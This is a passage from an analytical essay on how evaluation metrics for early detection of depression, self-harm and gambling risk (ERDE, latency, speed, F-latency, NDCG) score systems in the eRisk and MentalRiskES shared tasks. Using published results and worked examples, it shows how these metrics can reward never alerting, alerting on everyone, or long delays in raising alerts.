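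eRisk's version is defensible, because a miss already lowers recall and the original definition penalises it a second time. However, it makes speed meaningless on its own. In the 2021 gambling task, a run from the UPV-Symanto team had a perfect speed of 1 because its correct alerts typically came at the first writing, but it found only about 39 of the 164 gamblers and its F1 was 0.053.

eRisk also kept p at 0.0078, the value from the 2017 collection, instead of choosing it again for each dataset. A fixed value lets readers compare speeds across years, but it no longer has the meaning its inventors gave it. In the 2018 depression data, half speed would fall at 216 writings under their rule. With p at 0.0078, a latency of 216 gives a speed of 0.32.

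Neither way of setting p uses evidence about how quickly people come to harm. The median length of a history depends on how much people post and how far back the organisers could collect. At the average pace of the self-harm users in the 2021 data, it takes nearly five months to post the 142 writings that halve the score, and a system that typically alerts after seven weeks still has a speed of 0.81. That may be tolerable for a depression that lasts for years, but it looks very lenient for self-harm.

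### The twenty users again

The example from the discussion of ERDE has 20 users, two of them at risk. The system alerts on these two at their third and twelfth writings and raises one false alarm. Two of its three alerts are right, so precision is 0.67. Recall is 1, and F1 is (2 × 0.67 × 1)/(0.67 + 1) = 0.80.

The latency is the median of 3 and 12, which is 7.5. The penalties are 0.008 at the third writing and 0.043 at the twelfth, with a median of 0.025, so the speed is 0.975. F-latency is 0.80 × 0.975, or 0.78.

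The next table changes only what happens to the second at-risk user.

| Second at-risk user | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at writing 12 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| Alert at writing 40 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Alert at writing 60 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| No alert | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.50 |

ERDE5 is the same in every row, to three decimals, and ERDE50 changes only once, when the alert passes the deadline. F-latency falls gradually as the alert gets later, and drops much further if no alert comes. That pattern is more sensible for a condition in which late help is still useful.

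However, timing now has very little influence on the score. Alerting on both users at the first writing would have raised F-latency only from 0.78 to 0.80, while avoiding the single false alarm would have raised it to 0.97. When delays are a few dozen writings, F-latency depends mostly on F1. In the 2021 gambling test, for example, the latencies of the 26 runs ranged from 1 to 31 writings, and no run lost more than 12% of its F1 to lateness.

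The F1 component of F-latency also fixes the relative weight of false alarms and misses. Sadeque acknowledges that this will not suit every use. If a person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it, high recall may justify many false alarms. If the system contacts the user directly, precision matters more. ERDE has a setting for this balance, but F-latency does not.

### Scores for a ranked list

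All these measures assume that the system makes a final yes-or-no decision about each user. A service with human reviewers could instead rank users by estimated risk and have staff start from the top. Since 2019, eRisk's organisers have also evaluated such rankings. Parapar and colleagues rank users by the risk scores each system returns and report the ranking's quality after 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 writings.

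The simplest measure is *P@10*, the share of the top ten users who are at risk. It ignores the order within the ten. *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes the order into account. Each at-risk user adds more to the total the higher they rank, and dividing by the total for the best possible order gives a value between 0 and 1. NDCG@10 covers the first ten places and NDCG@100 the first hundred. After one writing in the 2021 gambling task, two runs each had nine gamblers in their top ten, for a P@10 of 0.9. Their NDCG@10 scores were 0.92 and 0.88, the second lower because that run ranked its one control user higher.

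Rankings can show problems that are not visible in final alerts. One gambling run, UNSL 4, had ten gamblers in its top ten after one writing and none after 100, and its NDCG@100 fell from 0.69 to 0.25. It still had a perfect speed of 1. Its latency was also 1, so at least half of its correct alerts were already final before the ranking got worse. Staff who worked from the updated list every day would have noticed the change quickly. In the best run of that year, UNSL 2, NDCG@100 rose from 0.85 after one writing to 1 after 100.

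These measures don't penalize delay. They score the list at four moments, and a reader has to compare the columns to see how early it became useful. They also give little information about the people further down. The gambling test had 164 gamblers among 2,348 users, so a system could have a perfect P@10 and still leave 154 gamblers outside the top ten. Even with a perfect NDCG@100, 64 gamblers would rank below the hundredth place, and whether anyone reaches them depends on how many users the staff have time to review.

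## What the formulas reward when followed to the letter

Some teams build their systems around these scores. *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2024) describes a system for that year's eRisk anorexia task that was trained with ERDE as its objective. Time-based scores were also used to choose between trained models, and the system did very well on ERDE50. Such training favours any behaviour that lowers the error, whether or not the score's designers intended it, so it matters which behaviours the formulas reward. The derivations below are new calculations from the published formulas, except where a source is credited.

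### Alerting on nobody, or on everybody

Suppose the cost of a false alarm equals the prevalence π, as Losada and Crestani suggested. A system that never alerts misses every at-risk user, at a cost of 1 each, and has no other costs. Its ERDE is therefore

π × 1 = π.

A system that alerts on everybody at the first writing misses nobody, but it raises a false alarm on every control user. Controls make up a share 1 − π of the group and each costs π. The delay cost at the first writing is practically zero in ERDE50, so the score is

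(1 − π) × π.

Results from real tests match this arithmetic. The runs in the last column had a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, which means they alerted on everybody.

| Test | At-risk users | Never alerting | Alerting on everybody (ERDE50) | Published ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, 2021 | 164 of 2,348 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.065 (RELAI, run 4) |
| Self-harm, 2021 | 152 of 1,448 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.094 (CeDRI, run 2) |
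| Depression, 2025 | 102 of 909 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.10 (Capy-team, all runs) |

The self-harm test also had a run at the other extreme. Birmingham's run 4 found none of the 152 at-risk users and scored 0.105.

Capy-team's alerts did not all come in the first round. Their median delays were between 1 and 2 rounds, and their ERDE5 was 0.11, slightly above the 0.10 for alerting on every user in the first round. A program that tossed a coin for each user in each round, and alerted the first time it landed heads, would be expected to get the same figures. This doesn't show that the team used such a method, but these scores don't distinguish its runs from coin tossing.

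Never alerting and alerting on everybody get nearly equal ERDE scores, differing by only π², because the false-alarm penalty is set to π, the share of people at risk. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them at risk, never alerting incurs a total penalty of 100, and alerting on everybody incurs 9,900 × 0.01, or 99. Alerting on everybody therefore scores slightly better under ERDE50, although it would send 10,000 cases to whoever has to follow up the alerts. Under ERDE5, never alerting scores better when fewer than about 1.8% of people are at risk, because even an alert at the first writing has a delay penalty of 0.018.

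The low false-alarm cost does discourage systems that always say no, as intended, but it does little to discourage systems that always say yes.

Losada and Crestani left the never-alert system out of their 2016 experiments because, they said, it would score 0 on all their measures. This is true of recall and F1 but not of ERDE, where 0 is a perfect score. Leaving it out removed a useful benchmark, since many serious systems do worse. In the 2021 self-harm test, 24 of the 55 runs had a worse ERDE5 than the 0.105 a system would get by never alerting. One of them, UNSL's run 0, found 91% of the at-risk users and had the best ERDE50 of all the runs.

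*Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (Bucur and Dinu, 2020) reports seven versions of a classifier on the 2018 depression data, with ERDE5 scores from 9.98% to 14.19%. Never alerting would have scored 9.63% (79/820), better than all seven. A reader comparing 9.98% with the winning score of 8.78% would be unlikely to guess that never alerting scores between them. The weekly chunks explain part of the weak ERDE5 results, since they made early alerts impossible for many users. On ERDE50, five of the seven versions score better than never alerting.

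### How sure a system has to be

ERDE also implies a rule for individual users. Suppose that after k writings a system puts the probability that a user is at risk at r, and that misses and very late alerts both cost 1, as in eRisk. If the system alerts now, the expected cost is

r × lc_o(k) + (1 − r) × c_fp.

If it never alerts on this user, the expected cost is r. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

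r × (1 − lc_o(k)) > (1 − r) × c_fp.

The term 1 − lc_o(k) equals 1/(1 + e^(k−o)), so the condition becomes

r/(1 − r) > c_fp × (1 + e^(k−o)).

The left side is the *odds* of risk, the probability that the user is at risk divided by the probability that they are not. The table gives the required probability for c_fp = 0.1 and the number of false alarms that one correct alert can offset.

| Delay in ERDE5 | Delay in ERDE50 | Risk needed to justify an alert | False alarms offset by one correct alert |
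|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 9.2% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 7 | 52 | 45.6% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 55 | 93.7% | 0.07 |
| 15 | 60 | 99.95% | 0.0005 |

Well before the deadline, the odds of risk needed to justify an alert are very low. With c_fp set to the prevalence π, the odds only have to exceed π, and an average user's odds, π/(1 − π), already do. A system that has learned nothing about a person can therefore lower its expected ERDE50 by alerting on them, which is the earlier result about alerting on everybody applied to a single user.

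The required confidence then climbs from 9% to nearly 100% within about fifteen writings. Ten writings after the deadline, even a system with 99% confidence scores better by not alerting. An alert at the 60th writing has an expected ERDE50 penalty of 0.99096, against 0.99000 for never alerting. The difference is tiny, but it favors the wrong decision, so a system tuned closely to ERDE50 gains nothing by alerting on anyone whose first clear signs appear at their 60th writing.

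A person being screened might post about games and football for a year and then begin to write about suicide. A correct alert soon after the first sign would earn almost no credit, because ERDE counts the delay from the first writing in the data.

*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* describes a correct alert after the deadline as counting like a false positive. With the 2017 costs, however, the penalty is much larger, the same as for a miss.

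The cause is the choice of c_tp, the cost of a very late alert, so changing it is an easy repair. With c_tp left open, the condition is

r/(1 − r) > c_fp/(1 − c_tp × lc_o(k)).

If c_tp is 0.5 and c_fp is 0.1, the risk required for an alert rises from 9% before the deadline to 17% after it, and stays there. The full cost is meant for settings in which late detection does severe harm, but staying silent about a person who is almost certainly at risk would be hardest to defend in those same settings.

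### Free waiting under ERDE50

The condition above compares alerting now with never alerting, but a system can also wait and decide later. Under ERDE50, waiting adds almost no penalty until shortly before the deadline. At the 40th writing, the delay penalty is 0.000045.

In the 2025 depression test, moving the alerts for all 102 depressed users from the first round to the 40th would add 102 × 0.000045, or 0.0046, to the total penalty. Each false alarm adds 0.112. Avoiding one false alarm therefore lowers the penalty about 24 times as much as alerting on every depressed user 39 rounds earlier. At those users' average pace, 39 rounds is about five and a half months.

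Waiting even longer can still improve ERDE50. If all 102 alerts came at round 44, the extra penalty would be 0.25, slightly more than the penalty for two false alarms. A system would therefore get a better score if reading 43 more threads per person let it avoid three false alarms among the 807 control users.

ERDE50's tolerance of delay would be justified if a service had good evidence that nothing is lost in the first 44 rounds, since it should then use them to gather evidence about the user. But eRisk applies the same deadline of 50 to gambling, self-harm and depression, and it kept that number when the unit changed from writings to threads. For the self-harm users in the 2021 data, the 40th writing comes about 40 days after the first on average. It is hard to believe that an alert loses no value in that time and almost all of it in the next three weeks.

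### Scores from different years

The penalty for a false alarm depends on the make-up of the test set, so it isn't always clear which value a paper used. For the 2018 depression data, Bucur and Dinu give the 2017 value, 0.1296. *IRIT at e-Risk 2018* (2018), a paper by one of the competing teams, gives the penalty as the share of positive cases in the test collection, which would be 0.096 for the 2018 depression test.

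The discrepancy can be larger than the gap between competing systems. Bucur and Dinu's most alert-prone version found about 69 of the 79 depressed users and raised roughly 390 false alarms. If they scored it with a false-alarm penalty of 0.1296, as they state, switching to 0.096 would lower its ERDE5 from 14.2% to about 12.6% without changing any of its decisions.

The rule gives even stranger results outside a test. Parapar and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that between 0.1% and 6% of adults have a gambling addiction, depending on the population. One missed gambler would count as much as 17 false alarms in a population where the rate is 6%, and as much as 1,000 where it is 0.1%. A mistaken alert presumably does about the same harm to the person who gets it in both populations.

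A fixed false-alarm cost would not make the years comparable, because each miss counts as an error of 1 at any prevalence, so the average error rises when a larger share of users is at risk. The rows below show the size of this effect for a hypothetical system that finds 80% of at-risk users, always early enough to avoid a delay cost, and raises false alarms on 5% of controls. These rates are the same in every test, while the false-alarm cost follows the prevalence. The 2017 and 2018 rows ignore the delays caused by chunks.

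| Test | Prevalence | ERDE50 of the same system | F1 of the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 2017 | 13.0% | 0.032 | 0.75 |
| Depression, 2018 | 9.6% | 0.024 | 0.71 |
| Gambling, 2021 | 7.0% | 0.017 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm, 2021 | 10.5% | 0.026 | 0.72 |
| Depression, 2025 | 11.2% | 0.027 | 0.73 |

The system looks almost twice as good on the gambling data as on the 2017 depression data when scored by ERDE50, where lower is better. But its F1, where higher is better, is worst on the gambling data. The gambling data has fewer at-risk users, so ERDE50 averages in fewer misses, and false alarms make up a larger share of the alerts, which lowers F1.

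Dividing ERDE by the prevalence, which is also the score for never alerting, corrects most of this. A system that never alerts then always scores 1, a perfect system scores about 0, and the hypothetical system scores between 0.243 and 0.247 in all five tests. The best ERDE50 scores in 2021 were 0.020 for gambling and 0.034 for self-harm, which makes detection of self-harm look 70% worse. Divided by prevalence, the scores become 0.29 and 0.32, a difference of only 13%.

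This adjustment removes only the effect of prevalence. The conditions, the amount of training data, the length of the histories and the unit of delay still differ. An agency choosing between two systems would learn far more by running both on the same people than by comparing scores published in different years.

### What the median leaves out

Speed leaves out missed users, so it can be based on very few people. In the 2025 test, run 1 from the COTECMAR-UTB team had a perfect speed of 1.00 but a recall of 0.01. Its precision was 0.25, so it must have raised four alerts, one of them correct. The team's run 0 found about 66 depressed users and had a speed of 0.74.

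Run 1 still scores low on F-latency because its F1 was 0.02. The harder problem is that speed uses a median, so it stays the same even if the later half of the alerts come much later.

Suppose a test has 1,000 users, 100 of them at risk, and a system finds all 100 without a false alarm. It alerts on 51 of them at their first writing and on the other 49 at their 1,000th. At the average pace of the self-harm users in the 2021 data, those 49 people would wait nearly three years. Because more than half of the alerts come at the first writing, the median delay is 1, so latency and speed are both 1. F1 is also 1, which gives a perfect F-latency.

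The next table shows what happens when one or two people move from the early group to the late one.

| Alerts at writing 1 | Alerts at writing 1,000 | Speed | F-latency | ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 49 | 51 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

Making two more people's alerts late drops F-latency from perfect to almost zero. The smooth penalty curve was meant to prevent such jumps, and it does for one person's delay, but the median delay can still jump when the delays fall into an early group and a late one. ERDE50 handles this case much better because it rises by only 0.001 for each person who gets a late alert. In the first row, it is already about half of the 0.1 scored for never alerting.

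Because latency is a median, a system can also raise its score by never alerting on some of the people who are slow to show signs. Suppose it alerts on 40 of the 100 at-risk users at the first writing and on the other 60 at the 200th, again with no false alarms. The latency is 200, and speed and F-latency are both 0.35. If the system never alerts on 21 of those 60, 79 correct alerts remain and the median falls to 1. Recall drops to 0.79 and F1 to 0.88, but speed rises to 1, so F-latency more than doubles to 0.88.

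This works only under eRisk's definition of latency. The original definition, in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, also includes missed users, so ignoring those 21 people would not reduce the latency if each had at least 200 writings.

An alternative is to publish the share of at-risk users who have had an alert by each of several delays, such as 1, 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 writings. In the first example, the shares would be 51% at each of the first four delays and 100% at the last, making it easy to see that 49% of at-risk users waited for more than 200 writings.

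### Severity and urgency

Suppose a depression test has two at-risk users, one with mild symptoms and a steady life, and another who is writing about plans for suicide. System A alerts on the first user at the third writing and misses the second, while system B does the reverse. If both systems treat the controls the same way, they get identical scores for ERDE, F1, latency, speed and F-latency.

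The formulas have no term for how ill somebody is or how soon they may come to harm. In ERDE every miss carries the same penalty, and in F1 every at-risk user counts once. The deadline is also the same for everyone, so a 40-writing delay carries the same penalty for a person in danger this week as for one whose depression has lasted ten years.

eRisk has tested severity separately. In 2021, Parapar and colleagues gave systems the complete posting histories of 80 people who had filled in Beck's Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 21 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 3. The systems had to predict the answers. The best run put 41% of people in the correct category, from minimal to severe depression. Every system received each history in one piece, so the task did not measure earliness.

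These severity scores also give dangerous symptoms no extra weight. The simplest is the share of questions answered correctly, so a mistake about suicidal thoughts lowers it by 1/21, the same as a mistake about appetite. Another measures how close the predicted answers are to the real ones. Answering 1 to every question scored 72.90% on it, against 73.17% for the best run, even though this gives identical answers for people with an active wish to die and people who have never considered suicide.

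The 2016 and 2017 tasks at CLPsych, a conference on language processing and clinical psychology, tested urgency directly. Trotzek and colleagues describe how systems ranked posts on a peer-support forum by how urgently a moderator needed to look at them. This is closer to the decision a crisis service has to make, although it concerns single posts and not when to raise an alert about a person.

The ERDE formula could easily be changed to account for severity. Instead of giving every miss a penalty of 1, the organisers could set a penalty of, say, 5 for missing someone with suicidal plans and 1 for missing someone with mild symptoms, and weight late alerts to match. But the early-detection collections label users only as at-risk or control, so somebody qualified would have to judge how severe each person's condition was and, harder still, when it became dangerous.

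### What a full set of scores can show

eRisk does not ask anyone to rely on a single number. Parapar and colleagues present latency, speed and F-latency as a complement to ERDE that captures other aspects of the problem, and Trotzek and colleagues had already called F1 "especially important" beside ERDE. Many of the faults above disappear when a reader looks at all of a system's published scores together.

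Systems that alert on nobody or everybody are easy to spot, because the first have a recall of 0 and the second have a precision equal to the prevalence. Recall also shows when a perfect speed is based on only a few correctly flagged people.

ERDE5 and speed both penalize the waiting that ERDE50 allows. If all the correct alerts in the 2025 test moved from the first round to the 40th, ERDE5 would rise by 0.11 and speed would fall from 1 to 0.85. Comparing the two ERDE scores also shows roughly when a run's correct alerts came, because subtracting one from the other cancels the penalties for misses and false alarms. UNSL's run 0 in the 2021 self-harm test had an ERDE5 of 0.125 and an ERDE50 of 0.034. The difference, multiplied by the 1,448 users, is about 132. The run made 139 correct alerts, so nearly all of them came after the 5-writing deadline but before the 50-writing one.

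Late alerts that are worthless under ERDE can also raise F1. F1 equals twice the number of correct alerts, divided by the number of alerts plus the number of at-risk users. One more alert, on a user whose probability of being at risk is r, adds 2r on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if r is more than half the current F1. For a system with an F1 of 0.6, any alert on a user with a probability above 30% improves the score, however late it comes. The same is true of F-latency, as long as the extra alert doesn't change the median delay much.

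All this helps a person who reads the results carefully. It helps less when a team has to choose one metric to train on, or an agency picks whichever system ranks first on one. A system trained to minimise ERDE50 can still learn to ignore late signs, and the harm would show up only afterwards, as lower recall.

Publishing more of the existing scores also can't show severity, because none of them measures it. To compare scores between years, readers have to adjust for prevalence themselves, using the figures eRisk publishes.

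The scores also don't reflect how long the longest delays are. The system described earlier alerts on 51 at-risk users at the first writing and on 49 at the 1,000th. A system that instead alerts on those 49 at the 60th would get the same values on all eight decision-based scores, with a precision, recall, F1, latency, speed and F-latency of 1, an ERDE5 of 0.050 and an ERDE50 of 0.049. At the pace of the 2021 self-harm users, the 49 people would wait nearly three years under the first system and about two months under the second.

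## What shared-task results show about the scores

Campaigns like eRisk are shared tasks, in which the organisers give every team the same data and score all the results in the same way. This makes them a good test of the scores themselves. Every system reads the same users' posts from the same server, so if two scores rank different systems first, the difference must come from the formulas.

Comparisons between the systems are less reliable because teams choose their own methods and some stop reading early. Parapar and colleagues list how many writings per user each team processed in the 2021 self-harm test. NuFAST processed six and Birmingham eleven, while three teams processed 1,999. A low median delay is not evidence of good timing if the program stopped after six writings.

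### Three scores, three winners in 2021

In the 2021 gambling task, RELAI's run 0 had the best ERDE5 of the 26 runs, and UNSL's run 2 had the best F1, ERDE50 and F-latency. The counts of correct alerts and false alarms in this section's tables are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Gambling, 2021 | RELAI run 0 | UNSL run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts (of 164 gamblers) | 162 | 154 |
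| False alarms (of 2,184 controls) | about 1,010 | 109 |
| Precision | 0.138 | 0.586 |
| F1 | 0.243 | **0.721** |
| Median delay | 1 | 11 |
| ERDE5 | **0.048** | 0.073 |
| ERDE50 | 0.036 | **0.020** |
| F-latency | 0.243 | **0.693** |

RELAI's run found eight more gamblers than UNSL's and raised about 900 more false alarms. It won on ERDE5 because its alerts came earlier. UNSL's ERDE5 of 0.073, multiplied by 2,348 users, gives a total error of about 171. UNSL's ten misses account for 10 of that and its false alarms for 7.6. The remaining 154 is one unit for each of its 154 correct alerts, so each gambler it found counted practically the same as a miss.

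A system that never alerted would have scored 0.070 on ERDE5, slightly better than the run with the best F1 and better than half of the 26 runs. The gamblers posted about once every 1.7 days on average, so with a median delay of 11 writings, the typical alert came about 17 days after the first post. It is hard to see why detecting a gambling problem in that time should earn no credit. The organisers named UNSL's run 2 the best overall, rather than going by ERDE5, and pointed out the poor classification accuracy of RELAI's run.

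The self-harm task of the same year had a different winner on each of ERDE5, ERDE50 and F1.

| Self-harm, 2021 | UPV-Symanto run 1 | UNSL run 0 | UNSL run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts (of 152 at-risk users) | 97 | 139 | 116 |
| False alarms (of 1,296 controls) | about 254 | 275 | 102 |
| Median delay | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| F1 | 0.385 | 0.491 | **0.627** |
| ERDE5 | **0.059** | 0.125 | 0.064 |
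| ERDE50 | 0.056 | **0.034** | 0.038 |
| F-latency | 0.385 | 0.472 | **0.622** |

UPV-Symanto's run missed 55 of the 152 people, 19 more than UNSL's run 4, and raised about 150 more false alarms. It still ranked first on ERDE5 because at least half of its correct alerts came at the first writing. I would not want a service to choose it for its ERDE5 score, since the typical alert from UNSL's run 4 came only two writings later.

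The disagreement between ERDE50 and F1 is more reasonable. UNSL's run 0 found 23 more people than its run 4 and raised 173 more false alarms, or about 7.5 for each additional person. The ERDE50 penalties for lateness were nearly the same for both runs, about 7 and 8 units, so timing explains almost none of the disagreement. One miss carried the same ERDE50 penalty as 9.5 false alarms, so ERDE50 favored run 0. A service that could check only five false alarms for each extra person found would choose run 4. The two scores weight misses and false alarms differently, and a service has to decide the relative harm of each for itself anyway.

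### A month's head start in 2025

In the 2025 depression test, HIT-SCIR had the best F1, but four runs from another team, Lotu-Ixa, led on ERDE5.

| Depression, 2025 | Lotu-Ixa run 3 | HIT-SCIR run 0 | HIT-SCIR run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts (of 102 depressed users) | 80 | 98 | 96 |
| False alarms (of 807 controls) | about 71 | about 38 | about 28 |
| Median delay, in threads | 1 | 4 | 8 |
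| F1 | 0.63 | 0.82 | **0.85** |
| ERDE5 | **0.05** | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ERDE50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| F-latency | 0.63 | 0.81 | **0.82** |

HIT-SCIR's run 4 found 16 more depressed people than Lotu-Ixa's run 3 and raised about 43 fewer false alarms. Misses and false alarms added about 30 units to Lotu-Ixa's ERDE5 penalty and about 9 to HIT-SCIR's. But late alerts added between 68 and 77 units to HIT-SCIR's penalty and at most 20 to Lotu-Ixa's, so Lotu-Ixa had the lower total despite making more errors. HIT-SCIR's median alert came seven threads later, which is about a month at the depressed users' average pace.

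HIT-SCIR's own runs show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Run 4's median alert came four threads later than run 0's. It raised about ten fewer false alarms but missed two more depressed users. Its ERDE5, an error score, was 50% higher, but its F-latency was 0.01 better.

Under ERDE50, all three runs tie with five others at 0.03. Rounding partly explains the tie, since Parapar and colleagues give the 2025 scores to two decimals and the 2021 scores to three. Lotu-Ixa's run 1 missed 21 people and raised about 95 false alarms. Those errors alone add at least 31.5 units of error, so its unrounded ERDE50 is just below 0.035. The unrounded score for HIT-SCIR's run 4 could be as low as 0.025.

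Some runs tie on ERDE50 even though they differ by more than rounding and would seem like opposites in a clinic. ELiRF-UPV's run 2 and FU-TU-DFKI's single run both have an ERDE50 of 0.07, but the first missed 54 of the 102 depressed users and raised ten false alarms, while the second missed three and raised about 480. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025), in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, say their own system tends toward overdiagnosis.

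### The late alerts behind a median of eight

HIT-SCIR's run 4 had a median delay of eight threads, a speed of 0.97 and the joint best ERDE50. From these scores, the system appears to find nearly every at-risk user quickly, and the published figures are enough to check whether it does.

1. An ERDE50 printed as 0.03 can be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. Multiplied by 909 users, that is a total cost of 22.7 to 31.8.
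2. Recall of 0.94 means 96 of the 102 depressed users, so there were six misses, which cost 6.
3. Precision of 0.77 means 124 or 125 alerts in all, so 28 or 29 were false. At 0.112 each, they cost 3.1 to 3.3.
4. Subtracting both leaves 13.5 to 22.7 for late correct alerts.

Correct alerts carry almost no penalty until shortly before the deadline, so roughly 14 to 22 of the 96 must have come around or after the 50th thread. The true number could be higher if several came close to the deadline, where the penalty for each is only about half a unit. Scores given to two decimal places don't allow a narrower range.

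Between 20 and 28 of the 102 depressed people, including the six the year's best classifier never flagged, had no alert from it after about fifty threads, or some seven months.

The same subtraction for Lotu-Ixa's run 3 leaves less than 2 units for lateness, so at least 78 of its 80 correct alerts came before the deadline, the 50th thread. HIT-SCIR had found about the same number by then, between 74 and 82 people. It finished the test 16 people ahead, but most of that lead came from people it found later. It also had far fewer false alarms. For a service that cares about the first half year, HIT-SCIR's advantage is therefore in precision. The recall column is misleading here because it also counts people found later.

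The 2021 scores allow a tighter estimate because they are given to three decimal places. The table shows the run with the best F1 in each test.

| Run | Correct alerts | Median delay | Correct alerts around or after the 50th writing or thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSL run 2, gambling 2021 | 154 | 11 | 28 to 31 |
| UNSL run 4, self-harm 2021 | 116 | 3 | 8 or 9 |
| HIT-SCIR run 4, depression 2025 | 96 | 8 | 14 to 22 |

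Speed was 0.96 or higher in both the gambling and depression tests, but about a fifth of the people the best system found waited several times longer than the median for an alert. The invented example of 51 early and 49 late alerts was extreme, but real systems also have long tails of late alerts.

### Why speed hardly changes the order

Sixteen teams took part in the 2026 depression test, which had 523 users and 500 rounds. Chiu reproduces the official scores for the best run from each of ten teams that completed the test. Chiu's row for Snugi-AI-v2 combines figures from more than one run, so the table below uses only that system's run 3. The NDCG@100 scores are for the rankings after 500 threads.

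| Team, 2026 | F1 | Median delay | Speed | F-latency | ERDE50 | NDCG@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUGETIME | **0.83** | 9 | 0.97 | **0.81** | **0.05** | 0.79 |
| UNED-GELP | 0.82 | 4 | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| INSA-Lyon | 0.80 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| UET-PsyWar | 0.78 | 14 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| LCDAA | 0.78 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Lotu-ixa | 0.76 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
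| erisk-cedri | 0.75 | 2 | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| HUTECH-NLP | 0.74 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | **0.05** | 0.85 |
| Snugi-AI-v2, run 3 | 0.72 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepCare | 0.71 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.09 | **0.91** |

Chiu doesn't give the number of depressed users, but the scores narrow the possible range. Run 3 of Snugi-AI-v2 missed 35% of them, and each miss counts as an error of 1. Its ERDE50 was below 0.075, so the prevalence can't be much above 20%. Run 1 missed 31%, and its median delay of 14 means that at most half of its correct alerts were late. Its ERDE50 was at least 0.085, which its errors could not have reached if fewer than about 12% of users were depressed. The test therefore had somewhere between 65 and 105 depressed users.

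Speed ranges only from 0.95 to 1.00, so F-latency is never more than 0.04 below F1. The largest change in rank is erisk-cedri's move from seventh on F1 to joint fourth on F-latency. In all four eRisk tests discussed here, the run with the best F1 also had the best F-latency, alone or tied. In the three tests for which both F1 and ERDE5 are available, no run had the best score on both.

The 2025 results were similar to those of the 2026 teams. Of the 50 runs in 2025, 49 had a speed of at least 0.91, and COTECMAR-UTB's run 0 had 0.74. Speed did fall to zero for the five NaCTeM runs in the 2021 self-harm test, whose median alert came at writing 1,999, so F-latency does penalize delays that long. But those runs also had an F1 of 0.193, so they were clearly poor systems even without the latency penalty.

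Despite this narrow range, the systems differed in timing. The median delays in the 2026 table run from 2 to 14 threads. If people posted at the pace of the depressed users in 2025, the typical alert came about four days after the first thread for the quickest team and eight weeks after it for the slowest. With *p* at 0.0078, that seven-week difference changes the score by about 5%, no more than the difference in F1 between neighbouring groups of teams. A run loses a tenth of its F1 only when its median delay reaches 27 threads.

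F-latency therefore does little to separate good systems by timeliness and works more like F1 with a tie-breaker. In a typical case, UNED-GELP scored 0.01 lower than HUGETIME on F1, but its median alert came five threads sooner, and the two tied on F-latency.

### A stricter clock in the Spanish campaigns

MentalRiskES is a series of shared tasks in Spanish with the same round-by-round design. Its posts come from the messaging service Telegram and, in 2025, also from the streaming site Twitch. Histories are short, so the organisers use ERDE30 instead of ERDE50, alongside ERDE5. Classification rankings use *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for at-risk users and for all other users. Close to half of the users are positive cases, compared with about a tenth in eRisk.

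*Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2023) reports results for the first edition. The test sets had 64 users with eating disorders out of 150 and 68 depressed users out of 149. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* gives results for the 2025 gambling task, which had 38 runs and 83 high-risk users out of 160.

| Task | Best macro-F1 | Best ERDE5 | Best ERDE30 | Best F-latency |
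|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, 2023 | CIMAT-NLP-GTO 0 (0.966) | BaseLine-RobertaLarge 1 (0.163) | CIMAT-NLP-GTO 0 (0.018) | CIMAT-NLP-GTO 0 (0.863) |
| Depression, 2023 | UMUTeam 0 (0.737) | VICOM-nlp 2 (0.275) | SINAI-SELA 0 (0.140) | SINAI-SELA 0 (0.720) |
| Gambling, 2025 | UNSL 2 (0.567) | VerbaNexAI-Lab 0 (0.274) | PLN-PPM-ISB 0 (0.242) | Robertuito (0.685) |

The eating-disorder task had the clearest winner in any of these campaigns, CIMAT-NLP-GTO's run 0, which classified 97% of users correctly and led on three of the four scores. Its ERDE5 of 0.334 was still slightly worse than the all-run average of 0.322. Its median delay was six posts, one past ERDE5's five-post deadline.

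F-latency penalized delay more steeply in the 2023 depression task than it does in eRisk. A median delay of 14 posts gave a speed of 0.79 in the depression task, compared with 0.95 in eRisk. The published speeds imply that the penalty reaches one half at about 28 posts in the eating-disorder task and 35 in the depression task, compared with 142 in eRisk.

The value of *p*, which sets the penalty for delay, can change how systems rank. UNSL's run 1 had a median delay of 14, and the baseline system BaseLine-Deberta had one of 2. Dividing F-latency by speed gives an F1 of 0.77 for UNSL and 0.73 for the baseline. With the MentalRiskES penalty, UNSL's F-latency was 0.61 and the baseline's was 0.72. With the eRisk penalty, the same alerts would have given both systems 0.73.

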